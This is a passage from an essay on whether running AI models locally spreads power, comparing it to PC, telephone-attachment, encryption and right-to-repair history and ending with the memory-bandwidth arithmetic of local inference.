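Nearly all of those machines depended on Intel's chip design and Microsoft's operating system, the program that manages the computer and runs other programs. Intel faced some competition from clones of its chips but still earned large returns. Microsoft had a stronger position because nobody could legally copy its system, and it collected between $10 and $50 for each machine sold with MS-DOS. The judge in the later antitrust case found that Microsoft's market share had exceeded 90% every year for a decade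 and had recently reached at least 95% (reprinted as *What Is Microsoft's Market Share for Intel-Compatible PC Operating Systems*, Jackson, 1999).

The US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. The trial court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by obstructing Netscape's web browser, which might eventually have let programs run on any operating system. In 2001 an appeals court upheld much of that ruling but overturned an order to split the company. Microsoft continued to dominate desktop computing, but Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that it ended up with little role in mass-market computing on the internet.

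IBM also declined more slowly than people often assume. In 1992, 11 years after the PC's launch, it still had 31.9% of the world software market by Campbell-Kelly's figures, compared with 9.9% for Fujitsu and 8.3% for Microsoft. *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) covers 30 years of competition between computing platforms and finds that new platforms typically started in segments the dominant ones did not serve, then challenged them from there. The PC, for example, started with hobbyists and spreadsheets rather than with mainframe work such as airline reservations.

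Individual users kept the freedom they had gained to run whatever software they chose through all these changes of leadership. Someone who bought a PC in 1995 almost certainly paid Microsoft, but could then write or install any program without Microsoft's permission or knowledge. The market had become concentrated again around a different product, but companies still had much less control over what people did with their machines than IBM had under its leases.

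### The right to attach a device to a telephone

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and controlled its customers' equipment. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. One forbidden device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. The maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and the commission sided with AT&T in 1955.

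A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (Bazelon, 1956). The FCC had found no physical harm to telephone equipment, but it objected that the cup, when pressed to the face for privacy, made the speaker's voice fainter and somewhat distorted at the other end. Judge David Bazelon pointed out that a caller could get the same result by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not forbid. He wrote that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

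Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, calls 1956 an important turning point in telecommunications. But AT&T read that year's Hush-A-Phone ruling narrowly, and its revised tariff still barred devices that connected the network to other systems. That ruled out the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that let a caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, made about 4,500 between 1959 and 1966, while the telephone companies warned customers that they could lose their service for using one.

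AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It said outside equipment would divide the responsibility for faults, and its makers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both points in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968). AT&T had not shown that it needed to ban harmless devices to run the network. The telephone companies could still exclude devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards. If a standard later changed, customers would have to rebuild their devices or stop using them, which the commission considered a normal risk of owning equipment.

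Another FCC (1968) document describes the Carterfone ruling as the end of an 11-year struggle, or "so we thought at the time." According to History of Computer Communications, some people inside AT&T had begun to question total control after a new chairman took over in 1967. Even so, the FCC noted that AT&T's new tariffs reserved dialing equipment for the telephone company, and customers who attached their own devices had to use a protective connector supplied by AT&T. In 1973 state regulators published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment had harmed service. The regulators had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision.

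In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program that replaced the connectors with testing. Once a manufacturer had shown that its device met technical limits, customers could plug it straight into the wall. Answering machines, fax machines and modems spread, and the telephone network kept working. This is good evidence against AT&T's claim that safety required a single supplier, but weaker evidence that attachments needed no control, because the devices had to pass a test first.

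AT&T lost its captive market for equipment, but whoever owned the wires kept a great deal of power. The government broke up AT&T in 1984 and created seven regional telephone companies. In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu describes how these companies merged until one of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. The dispute over attachments returned with mobile networks. Wu argued in 2007 that carriers were deciding which handsets could join their networks and disabling features that threatened their revenue. He wanted regulators to apply the Carterfone principle to them.

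### Free code on rented computers

Modems let people at home dial into any computer that accepted calls. The internet extended this freedom by letting anyone put a server online or distribute a program without a network owner's approval. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls such technologies "generative" because people can contribute to them without being selected by their makers.

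Free software lowered the cost of taking part in computing. Richard Stallman started the GNU project in 1983 to build an operating system that anyone could study, change and share. In 1991 Linus Torvalds released Linux, which supplied the core that GNU still lacked. Companies such as Sun Microsystems, which sold servers with their own versions of the Unix operating system, lost much of their business to Linux on cheap PC hardware. Microsoft never dominated servers as it did desktops.

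The business of running servers then became concentrated. Amazon began renting out computing capacity by the hour in 2006, much of it on Linux. Synergy Research Group estimates that by mid-2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. Every hosting company could use the same free software, so they competed on things large firms could afford more easily, such as data centers, cheap electricity and engineers on call at night. Customers also found it slow and expensive to move their stored data to a rival.

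Open-source licenses did little to prevent this. The license that covers Linux requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. A cloud company that keeps the program on its own servers and sells access to it isn't distributing it, so it doesn't have to share its changes. The database company MongoDB changed its license in 2018 to stop cloud providers from selling its software as a service without sharing their code, and Elastic, which makes search software, adopted similar restrictions in 2021. Amazon responded by developing its own version of Elastic's software from the last open release. Moonshot's $20 million revenue threshold for Kimi K3 is aimed at the same weakness in free licenses.

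On phones, Google and Apple gained control through their app stores. Google publishes Android's core code, but a manufacturer needs a contract with Google to include its app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring manufacturers that wanted the store to install its search app and browser as well. A court later reduced the fine slightly. Apple keeps most of the iPhone's software closed and has approved the apps in its store since 2008. In 2019 it removed HKmap.live, an app that showed where police were during the Hong Kong protests, saying people had used it to target officers. In 1995, Microsoft had no comparable way to remove a program from every PC.

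Zittrain had predicted a turn toward devices that their makers control remotely. A machine that runs anybody's code will also run viruses, and he expected frightened users to prefer something safer and more restricted. He warned that courts and governments could then use the makers' control. In 2006 a Texas judge ordered EchoStar, which had infringed a patent belonging to its rival TiVo, to disable recording on most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes, though an appeals court suspended the order. Bostrom's fear that wide access could lead to surveillance follows similar reasoning, with far more at stake. Fear of viruses probably explains only part of the shift to restricted phones, since people also bought iPhones because they were convenient and pleasant to use.

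Wu sees a longer cycle, in which information industries begin open and end up controlled by one company or a few. His examples are the telephone, radio, film and television. These industries are few and mostly American, so his book is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing how often the cycle occurs.

Because the code was free, customers who could run it themselves were still able to leave the cloud. The software company 37signals moved its main applications from Amazon's cloud to its own servers in 2023 and said the following year that its annual cloud bill had fallen from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. It had experienced engineers and steady demand, which many cloud customers lack.

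### Encryption and the police

Encryption is the closest precedent for today's argument over dangerous models, because governments warned that criminals and terrorists would benefit if everyone had it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. US law treated such software as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a license. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years before prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. By then, copies had spread around the world, and MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, a form the export rules did not cover.

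The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Its Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls but leave investigators a way in:

1. Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it.
2. For every call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key that scrambled the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a block of data containing that temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
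4. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key, unlock the temporary one and listen.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, and then use the strong encryption without giving the government access. The scheme was failing commercially anyway. Few private customers wanted a phone with a built-in way for the government to listen, and they could get encryption elsewhere.

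Export controls on encryption lasted longer. For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, which took eight days. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and civil liberties groups challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began to allow exports of retail encryption products of any strength after a one-time review.

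Legal access to encryption did not give most people private communications. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 volunteers to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and only a third managed it within 90 minutes. The companies that carried email could still read most of it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the US National Security Agency was obtaining users' data from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other firms. Encrypted messaging reached the general public mainly when large platforms turned it on for everyone. Facebook's WhatsApp finished doing so for more than a billion people in 2016, using an open-source protocol from the developers of the messaging app Signal. Early supporters of encryption had valued the independence it gave individuals, but it spread through one of the largest companies in the world. WhatsApp can't read the messages,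 but it can still see who contacts whom.

The effect on policing is harder to measure. US courts began to report on encryption in wiretaps in 2001. The first reports that encryption had kept investigators from the content came in 2012, when there were four such cases and courts authorized 3,395 wiretaps. These figures show that the early warnings were exaggerated for telephone surveillance. They are weak evidence about the years after 2012, when phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default, and they omit cases in which police never sought a wiretap because they expected it to fail.

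Police adapted to encryption by using location records and cloud backups, and by hacking. From 2019 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran An0m, an encrypted phone service for criminals, and read about 27 million of their messages. The operation led to more than 800 arrests. This approach works against groups that police already suspect, but it doesn't replace scanning platforms for child abuse images. Finding such an image may be the first sign that a crime has occurred, and scanning is much harder when the platform can't read what its users send.

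Intelligence agencies lost most of their power to decide how strong civilian encryption could be. Some of that power passed to the companies that build encryption into their products, and governments now pressure those companies. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the UK government secretly ordered it to provide access. People who encrypted their files at home with a separate program were unaffected.

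### How well the comparison fits local AI

Local models share some features with each of these technologies, but they cost much more to replace and to run.

| | Who can supply a better version | Cost of using it once more | Can anyone withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC program | A software company or volunteers | Almost nothing | Rarely, before programs began checking in online |
| Telephone attachment | Any manufacturer that meets the standard | Almost nothing | The telephone company can disconnect the line |
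| Encryption program | A small team or volunteers | Almost nothing | No |
| Local model | For a new frontier model, an organization that can pay for a huge training run | Electricity and time on a chip | No |

Lotus built the leading personal computer spreadsheet for $1 million, and volunteers improved Linux through small contributions that added up. Volunteers can adapt an open-weight model in much the same way, but they have not been able to train a frontier model, and staying at the frontier takes a new billion-dollar training run each year. People who run models locally therefore depend on continued releases in a way that PGP's users never did.

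Running costs matter even more for the distribution of power. A company with a thousand PCs got no better answer from a spreadsheet than a shopkeeper did with one. With an AI model, someone with more chips can run longer reasoning, make more attempts at a problem and use more agents at once. The PC's history is therefore too hopeful a guide to what personal ownership does in contests where the amount of computing matters. The comparison works well for a private task that one machine can finish, such as the journalist's translation.

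Local AI models are easier to replace than Microsoft's operating system was. Microsoft's monopoly rested on thousands of programs that ran only on that system. Models take in and return ordinary language, so a user can often switch between them without rewriting much. Switching could become harder if assistants build up years of memories about their users and connect closely to the users' other software.

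The telephone cases suggest a sensible rule that a company seeking to ban its competitors' products should have to produce evidence of harm. But the FCC could wait for proof because a bad attachment might cause noise on a line, and the telephone company could disconnect it. Nobody can disconnect a downloaded model, and the harm Amodei fears is an epidemic, so testing before release suits AI models better than waiting for damage. The tester's independence also matters. AT&T judged outside devices while selling competing ones, and a closed AI company that helped write the tests for open models would have the same conflict of interest.

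Clipper's failure suggests that controls built into open models may not last. People avoided the controlled product when they could get an uncontrolled one, and a researcher found a way around the controls anyway. The export rules failed for a related reason, since foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves. Far fewer organizations can train a frontier model than could write an encryption program, so governments have more leverage over new models than they had over PGP, but they have little leverage over weights that people have already downloaded.

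In all of these cases, power tended to go to whoever controlled what remained scarce or hard to copy, such as Microsoft's operating system, the telephone wires, the large data centers and the app stores. For AI, the obvious equivalents are chips and training runs. This pattern supports Amodei's prediction about where power goes once weights are free. But spreading the technology still benefited users. PC owners could run what they liked, telephone customers could choose their equipment, and people who encrypted their own files kept them private even when a government put pressure on Apple.

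Legal rights also lasted longer than voluntary openness. IBM could not withdraw its customers' right to buy machines and parts while the decree was in force. But it tried to move the industry to a partly proprietary design once clones had cut into its sales, and the database companies tightened their licenses when Amazon became a competitor. AI developers that release weights today can likewise stop releasing them with the next model.

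None of the four episodes directly tests the fear that political power will become concentrated. Encryption comes closest because it limits what a state can read, but none of these histories includes a small group that tried to use computers to seize a country and failed because citizens had computers too.

Four cases cannot show how often decentralization lasts. These four are famous because control did loosen and something interesting followed. A fair count would include largely forgotten attempts, such as the personal servers and peer-to-peer social networks that never attracted many users. The cases also depend on one another. The Carterfone decision cleared the way for cheap modems, modems connected PCs to the internet, and the internet carried PGP abroad. All four took place largely in the United States, under its courts and regulators, and AT&T and Microsoft each appear in more than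 one of them. Even if control became concentrated again in all four, they give no basis for estimating the probability that the same will happen with AI.

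## What the right-to-repair fights show about owners' control

IBM's 1956 settlement gave its customers a right to spare parts and repair manuals, most of what they needed to keep a machine running. A modern tractor or phone also contains software, which its maker can use to decide who repairs the machine, with which parts, and sometimes whether it runs at all. American and European lawmakers have spent more than a decade trying to return some of this control to owners. The results show how much a legal right over a device changes what its maker does.

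### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can lock a device's software so that only people with the manufacturer's credentials can read or change it. It can also withhold the diagnostic tool needed to interpret fault codes, so the owner knows something is wrong but can't tell what it is.

Parts pairing goes further. The maker gives a part, such as a phone screen, its own digital identity, and the device's main computer stores a list of the original parts' identities. If the computer detects a part that isn't on the list, it may turn off a feature or display a warning, even if the part is genuine and works. Only the maker's software can add the new part to the list.

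The maker of a connected device can, for years after selling it, send an update that changes how it works or an instruction that disables it. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. Locking the stolen machines was popular, but the same lock would work on a machine whose owner had paid for it.

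In the United States, copyright law supports these technical controls. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and a tractor's control program is a copyrighted work. In 2004 two appeals courts set some limits by ruling against a maker of garage-door openers and a maker of printers that had used section 1201 against suppliers of compatible products. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also grant exemptions, which have covered vehicle repair, including tractors, since the 2015 round. But an exemption allows an owner to break the lock without allowing anyone to sell a tool for breaking it, so it does little for farmers who can't write such a tool themselves.

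### Cars and remote access

Massachusetts voters approved the first American right-to-repair law for cars in 2012, with about 86% in favor. The law required carmakers to sell owners and independent garages the same diagnostic information and tools that dealers got, on fair terms. Carmakers did not want a different law in every state, so in January 2014 they agreed to follow similar terms nationwide.

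The 2012 law largely left out telematics, the systems that send data from a car to its maker over a mobile network. As carmakers moved diagnostic data onto these systems, independent garages feared that the old plug under the dashboard would become useless. A second ballot measure, in 2020, required cars with telematics to have an open platform, starting with the 2022 model year. The platform would let owners see their car's mechanical data in an app and authorize a garage to read it and send commands for repairs. Carmakers spent roughly $25 million opposing the measure, and parts sellers and repair businesses spent roughly the same amount supporting it. Three-quarters of voters approved it.

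The carmakers' trade association sued within weeks, arguing that no company could build the platform in time without removing security protections that federal law required. Subaru and Kia complied by turning off telematics in new cars sold to Massachusetts residents, so the law no longer applied to those cars. Their owners lost features such as remote start and automatic crash alerts.

The carmakers also had some federal support. In June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told them not to comply, because an attacker who got into an open platform could send steering or braking commands to many cars at once. Two months later the agency accepted a compromise that let carmakers provide the data over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, so a mechanic or an attacker would have to be near the car. A federal judge ruled for the state in February 2025, and the association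 appealed.

In the Bluetooth compromise, the agency took the security objection seriously but did not let it decide the whole dispute. The serious danger was remote access to thousands of cars, and an owner mostly needs access to one car nearby, so the agency could reduce the danger and keep most of the benefit.

### Farm machines

On January 8, 2023, Deere and the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' group, signed a memorandum of understanding in which Deere promised farmers and independent shops access to tools, manuals and software. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Deere could still protect its trade secrets and stop users from overriding safety features. In return, according to Foley & Lardner's *Let's Make a Deal*, the federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support any repair law that went beyond the memorandum. If a state passed one anyway,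 either side could withdraw on 15 days' notice.

Deere had therefore made a voluntary promise and received help in preventing a binding one. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the tools promised in such memorandums were often unavailable, worse than the dealers' or unreasonably expensive, and that farmers had little means of enforcing the agreements.

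The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued Deere in January 2025, together with a group of states that grew to five. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged that Deere gave its full repair software only to authorized dealers and sold everyone else a weaker version that lacked many functions needed for a complete repair. Dealers therefore had 100% of the market for repairs that required the full version. The complaint also alleged that Deere cited the weaker version and the memorandum to argue against state repair bills.

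Deere denied acting illegally and has long said that the restrictions affect very little. In a document on the North Carolina legislature's website, it said that less than 2% of repairs need reprogramming, and that about 25 of the more than 5,000 parts in its latest combine harvester do. The FTC's answer to such figures was that a farmer with a broken combine often can't tell in advance whether the repair will need the dealer's software, and may prefer one visit to two. A lock on a few repairs can therefore send many others to the dealer. Similarly, a company that needs a frontier model for one job in fifty may buy all its AI from the provider that can handle that one.

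The parties filed a settlement on July 8, 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would require Deere, for ten years, to offer owners and independent shops repair resources equivalent to its dealers', on fair and reasonable terms. These would cover resetting electronic locks, installing software on replacement controllers and restarting a machine after an emissions fault has shut it down. Once more than half of Deere's US dealer locations had a new tool, Deere would have to offer it to owners and independent shops too. Deere would have to report to the FTC every 60 days until it had provided all the resources, and then annually. Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations.

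The FTC notes that a settlement like this has the force of law only once the judge signs it, and the agency still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime, according to Tallahatchie News' *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access*. The FTC's chairman had originally voted against suing. Ferguson (2026) explained that he thought the lawsuit had interrupted negotiations that might have helped farmers sooner. That is possible, although Deere had been making promises about repair for years before anyone sued it.

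In April, Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reported that the court had given preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for January 19, 2027. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and one of the original lead plaintiffs, objects that the money is inadequate.

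The FTC order gives owners access to Deere's software but doesn't make them independent of Deere. They will license the software, and the company will check their credentials and confirm that they may see a given machine's details. Until the end of 2026, Deere doesn't have to let them diagnose and reprogram a machine offline. An owner whose machine has a fault that Deere has never seen must still wait for the company to investigate it, according to a Wired article quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

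### Phones and household goods

By August 2026, eight American states had some kind of repair law, and legislators in 22 states had introduced more than 50 bills that year (Bode, 2026, *'Right To Repair' State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent*). The laws vary widely. New York's covers only electronics first made or sold from July 2023 onward, because the governor insisted on narrowing it before she signed. California requires makers to supply parts, tools and manuals for seven years after they last produce a model that costs $100 or more.

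Oregon's 2024 law was the first to restrict parts pairing. For devices made after January 1, 2025, a maker may not use pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce the device's performance or show the owner misleading warnings about the part. Google supported the bill, but Apple opposed it, arguing that a replacement fingerprint or face sensor from an unknown source could compromise the data on the phone. Two weeks after the governor signed it, Apple announced it would let repairers use secondhand Apple parts in some iPhones. It also said it would extend its theft lock to parts, to stop thieves from stripping stolen phones and selling the pieces. The timing suggests the law had some influence, though Apple already faced pressure elsewhere and said it had been working on the change for two years.

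A right-to-repair law doesn't guarantee that companies will comply. Techdirt's *Companies Are Simply Ignoring Many New State 'Right To Repair' Laws* made this complaint in 2024, and Bode, who writes for Techdirt and supports repair laws, still considered enforcement nonexistent two years later. Oregon's attorney general can't seek penalties until July 2027. The strongest American remedy so far, the Deere order, came from antitrust law.

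The European Union's Directive 2024/1799, which has applied since July 31, 2026, requires makers of listed products, including washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets, to repair them for consumers after the legal guarantee ends, free or at a reasonable price. Makers can't use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, and they can't refuse a job just because someone else has worked on the product. A consumer who chooses repair under the guarantee gets another year of coverage. The original list leaves out laptops, which many people use to run local models.

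### The makers' objections and the record so far

Manufacturers defend repair restrictions by saying that amateurs may injure themselves, that independent shops may steal customers' data, and that repair tools help hackers and people who want to disable pollution controls. The FTC examined such claims in *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, and found "scant evidence" for them. It accepted that a punctured lithium battery can catch fire, but manufacturers gave it no data showing that independent repairers were less careful than authorized ones. It also found no empirical evidence that independent shops were more likely to misuse customers' data.

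The report is persuasive about ordinary repairs. But it relied heavily on submissions from companies and the public, so it shows that makers failed to prove their case when asked, not that every restriction is needless. The FTC later alleged in its complaint that Deere already enables such repairs in other countries without undue risk, and that car and truck makers do the same in the United States.

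The pollution objection has the best evidence. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, releasing some 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides. Owners could buy the software to do this without any repair law, which weakens the case for blaming those laws. But the removals do show that many owners will use control over a machine in ways that harm strangers when doing so saves money or adds engine power. The agency responded by prosecuting companies that sold devices for removing the controls, and the Deere order allows the emissions override only in connection with a repair.

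There is little evidence about prices. One court document in the farmers' case, which Tsai's page cites through another article, estimates that the $99 million would repay between 26% and 53% of what farmers were overcharged. That implies total overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million, or at most about $900 to $1,900 since 2018 for each of the 200,000 or more expected class members. These figures are estimates of what the restrictions cost farmers before the settlement, and nobody yet knows how much of that the new tools will save.

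Deere's current repair software starts at $195 per machine a year, according to Construction Equipment's *Deere Answers Call for Self Repair*. After a year it had about a thousand daily users, in a country with 1.8 million farms. Daily use may understate how many people rely on the software, because farmers need it only when something breaks. A thousand daily users could mean more than 180,000 people over the year if each opened it on two days, or close to a thousand if the same mechanics used it every morning. The figure also excludes farmers who never open the software but get a better price from a dealer who knows they could.

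There seems to be no good before-and-after study of repair prices or repair rates under the state electronics laws, and the EU directive is too new to have produced results. *Right to Repair: Pricing, Welfare, and Environmental Implications*, by Chen Jin, Luyi Yang and Cungen Zhu, models a maker that responds to cheaper repair by changing the price of its new products, and finds that consumers could end up worse off in some cases.

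There is also no documented wave of injuries or hacked devices traced to a repair law. That is fairly reassuring about the 2012 Massachusetts law, since problems have had more than a decade to appear. It is little evidence about the safety of the 2020 law, because carmakers resisted that law for years and almost nobody has used the open platform it called for.

### How far the comparison with AI reaches

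| With a machine | With an AI model | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker disables a tractor remotely | A provider ends access to a closed model | The farmer owns the tractor, while the AI customer bought a service |
| An update changes how a phone works | A provider changes the model behind its service | The phone's owner can sometimes refuse the update |
| The maker sells parts and manuals | A developer releases weights | A part fits one machine, while anyone can copy weights |
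| Owners license the dealers' repair software | Customers get the same model, on the same terms, as favored partners | The provider still runs the model |

The analogy is weak, first, because customers don't own closed models. Repair law starts from a sale. The farmer bought the combine, so Deere should not be able to decide who fixes it. Someone who pays monthly for a closed model hasn't bought a copy, so a right to repair would not entitle them to the weights, even if the provider retired the model or altered it overnight. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a section 1201 exemption that researchers had requested to test AI systems for bias and other flaws. Its main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. Permission to break digital locks would do little to give outsiders access to a model that runs on a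 company's own servers.

Lawmakers could give customers a new right to keep using a service after its provider ends it. Stop Killing Games, a European campaign that gathered more than a million signatures, wants publishers to leave a purchased video game playable after they shut down its servers. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to release a model's weights, or place them with another host, when it stops offering the model. This would help customers who depend on an exact version, but the model would already be old by then, so the rule would do little to limit the power of whoever runs the newest one.

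Repair laws also require something closer to a regulated service than to open weights. The Deere order makes the company serve outsiders on the same terms as insiders, but lets it keep its source code and copyright. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule that a provider can't reserve its best model for favored partners or cut off a customer for using a competitor. Such a rule could weaken providers' power as gatekeepers without requiring them to release their weights. But the provider could still read every request, which is the main thing the journalist with the leaked emails wants to avoid. Open weights give her more control than the right to repair has given any farmer, because she can run the model on her own computer.

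The comparison's second weakness is that a badly repaired tractor mostly endangers its driver, while an altered AI model can harm strangers. Each tractor also needs its own repair, but once one person removes the safeguards from an open model, everyone else can download the altered copy. Diesel trucks are a better comparison than tractors because their owners' modifications did harm other people and software spread the method. Still, regulators can measure the damage from half a million dirty trucks and reduce it over time, unlike the damage from a pandemic started with an altered model's help.

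The car compromise doesn't work for AI models either. Bluetooth worked for cars because the danger came from remote access, while owners benefited from local access. With a dangerous model, both the danger and the benefit come from the local copy. Developers can still limit what a model learns before they release it, but after that, requiring a short-range connection can't separate careful owners from careless ones.

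Like the telephone cases, the repair fights support requiring a company that seeks a restriction to produce evidence of harm. A developer that sells closed models and warns against open ones might have a stronger case than Deere did, since the possible harm is far larger.

People who run models at home also depend on having control over the chip itself. In 2021 Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 graphics card to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit. A chipmaker could restrict AI work in a similar way, and most repair laws would not help the owner, because the card would be working as its maker intended.

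### A right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect owners from the government instead. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on April 16, 2025. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the law's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already passed a law protecting bitcoin miners in 2023.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, so it almost certainly covers model weights on a laptop. Any state or local restriction on owning or using these things for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Courts call this test strict scrutiny, and they strike down most rules they apply it to.

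The compelling interests listed in the act include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centers, such as excessive noise. The list isn't complete, so a court could add others. A Montana ban on every large open model would probably fail the test, while a ban on one model that had helped testers design a pathogen might pass. An earlier draft required operators of AI-run critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to be able to disable the AI. The final version requires them only to have a risk management policy.

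For now, Montana's act mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies. It does not restrain companies, so an owner has no claim under it if a provider closes an account or a phone maker blocks a program. It does not change copyright law, including section 1201, and it can't stop Congress or a federal agency from restricting open models. A later Montana legislature could repeal it or pass a conflicting law, because it is an ordinary statute. New Hampshire legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment, which would be harder to undo.

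The first known uses of Montana's Right to Compute Act have involved data centers rather than home computers. After Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data center in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of county voters for any such project. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, quotes Mark Morse, chair of the Yellowstone County Commission, on the county's position under the act: "We don't know what we have the power to do." The law had an effect without a lawsuit because officials were unsure of their authority.

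The lawsuit came from a much smaller company, a local firm called CubCloud AI. *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* (Volheim, 2026) reports that the Missoula City Council tightened its zoning rules for data centers in October 2026. CubCloud sued on November 4. It argues that the city's rules prevent it from expanding and are too broad to satisfy the act, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026). The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government, represents CubCloud.

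CubCloud's complaint is reasonable if the city has applied rules meant for enormous facilities to a small local business, which could be the kind of competitor that makes computing less concentrated. But the act does not distinguish between CubCloud's servers, a 5,000-acre campus and a model running on a home computer. The company with the most chips can use the same right to defend them, and it can afford more lawyers.

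## What local machines can run, and who owns the rest of the capacity

How much AI a laptop or data center can run depends mainly on how much memory it has and how fast that memory can deliver a model's weights to the processor.

### Why memory limits speed

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. For each token, the processor has to read every weight the model uses. Then it reads weights all over again for the next token. Processors can usually calculate faster than memory can supply the weights, so the top speed for one user is roughly

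*tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token*,

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory delivers each second.

A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, fills 15 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. If it has to read every weight for each token, it can generate at most 1,000 / 15, or about 67, tokens a second. A processor twice as fast would not raise that limit. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 raises it fourfold, because the model is a quarter of the size.

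The journalist's laptop has slower memory but runs a smaller model. Gemma 4 12B takes up 6.7 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a laptop that reads 135 gigabytes a second could generate at most 20 tokens a second, about four times as fast as most people read. Her forty pages come to perhaps 25,000 tokens, so a full translation would take around 20 minutes at that speed.

The model has to process the emails before it can write, and the processor's calculation speed limits this step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. (Epoch is a nonprofit research group that tracks AI models and hardware but sells neither. OpenAI has funded one of its benchmarks.) Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per input token, but the processor can work on all the input tokens in parallel. For 12 billion weights and 25,000 tokens, the total is 600 trillion operations. A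 laptop that performs 5 trillion operations a second would take two minutes, and a current data-center chip would take well under a second.

Real speeds fall below the ceiling, partly because the model also has to read the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, for every new token. Long conversations therefore use more memory and run more slowly.

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel calls it a "happy accident" that one person's use of a model depends mostly on memory bandwidth. A single user can't keep a powerful processor busy, so an ordinary machine with decent memory loses less from having a weak processor than one might expect. Raffel, a computer scientist who wants people to move from the big AI providers to local models, also admits that setting one up is still a chore, because the user has to work out which models fit, which compressed version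 to choose and which program runs it best.

Speculative decoding gets around part of the memory limit. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. Epoch estimates that the best versions triple the speed at which a model generates text when memory is the bottleneck. This also works on home machines that have room for the draft model.

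### Why data centers make tokens more cheaply

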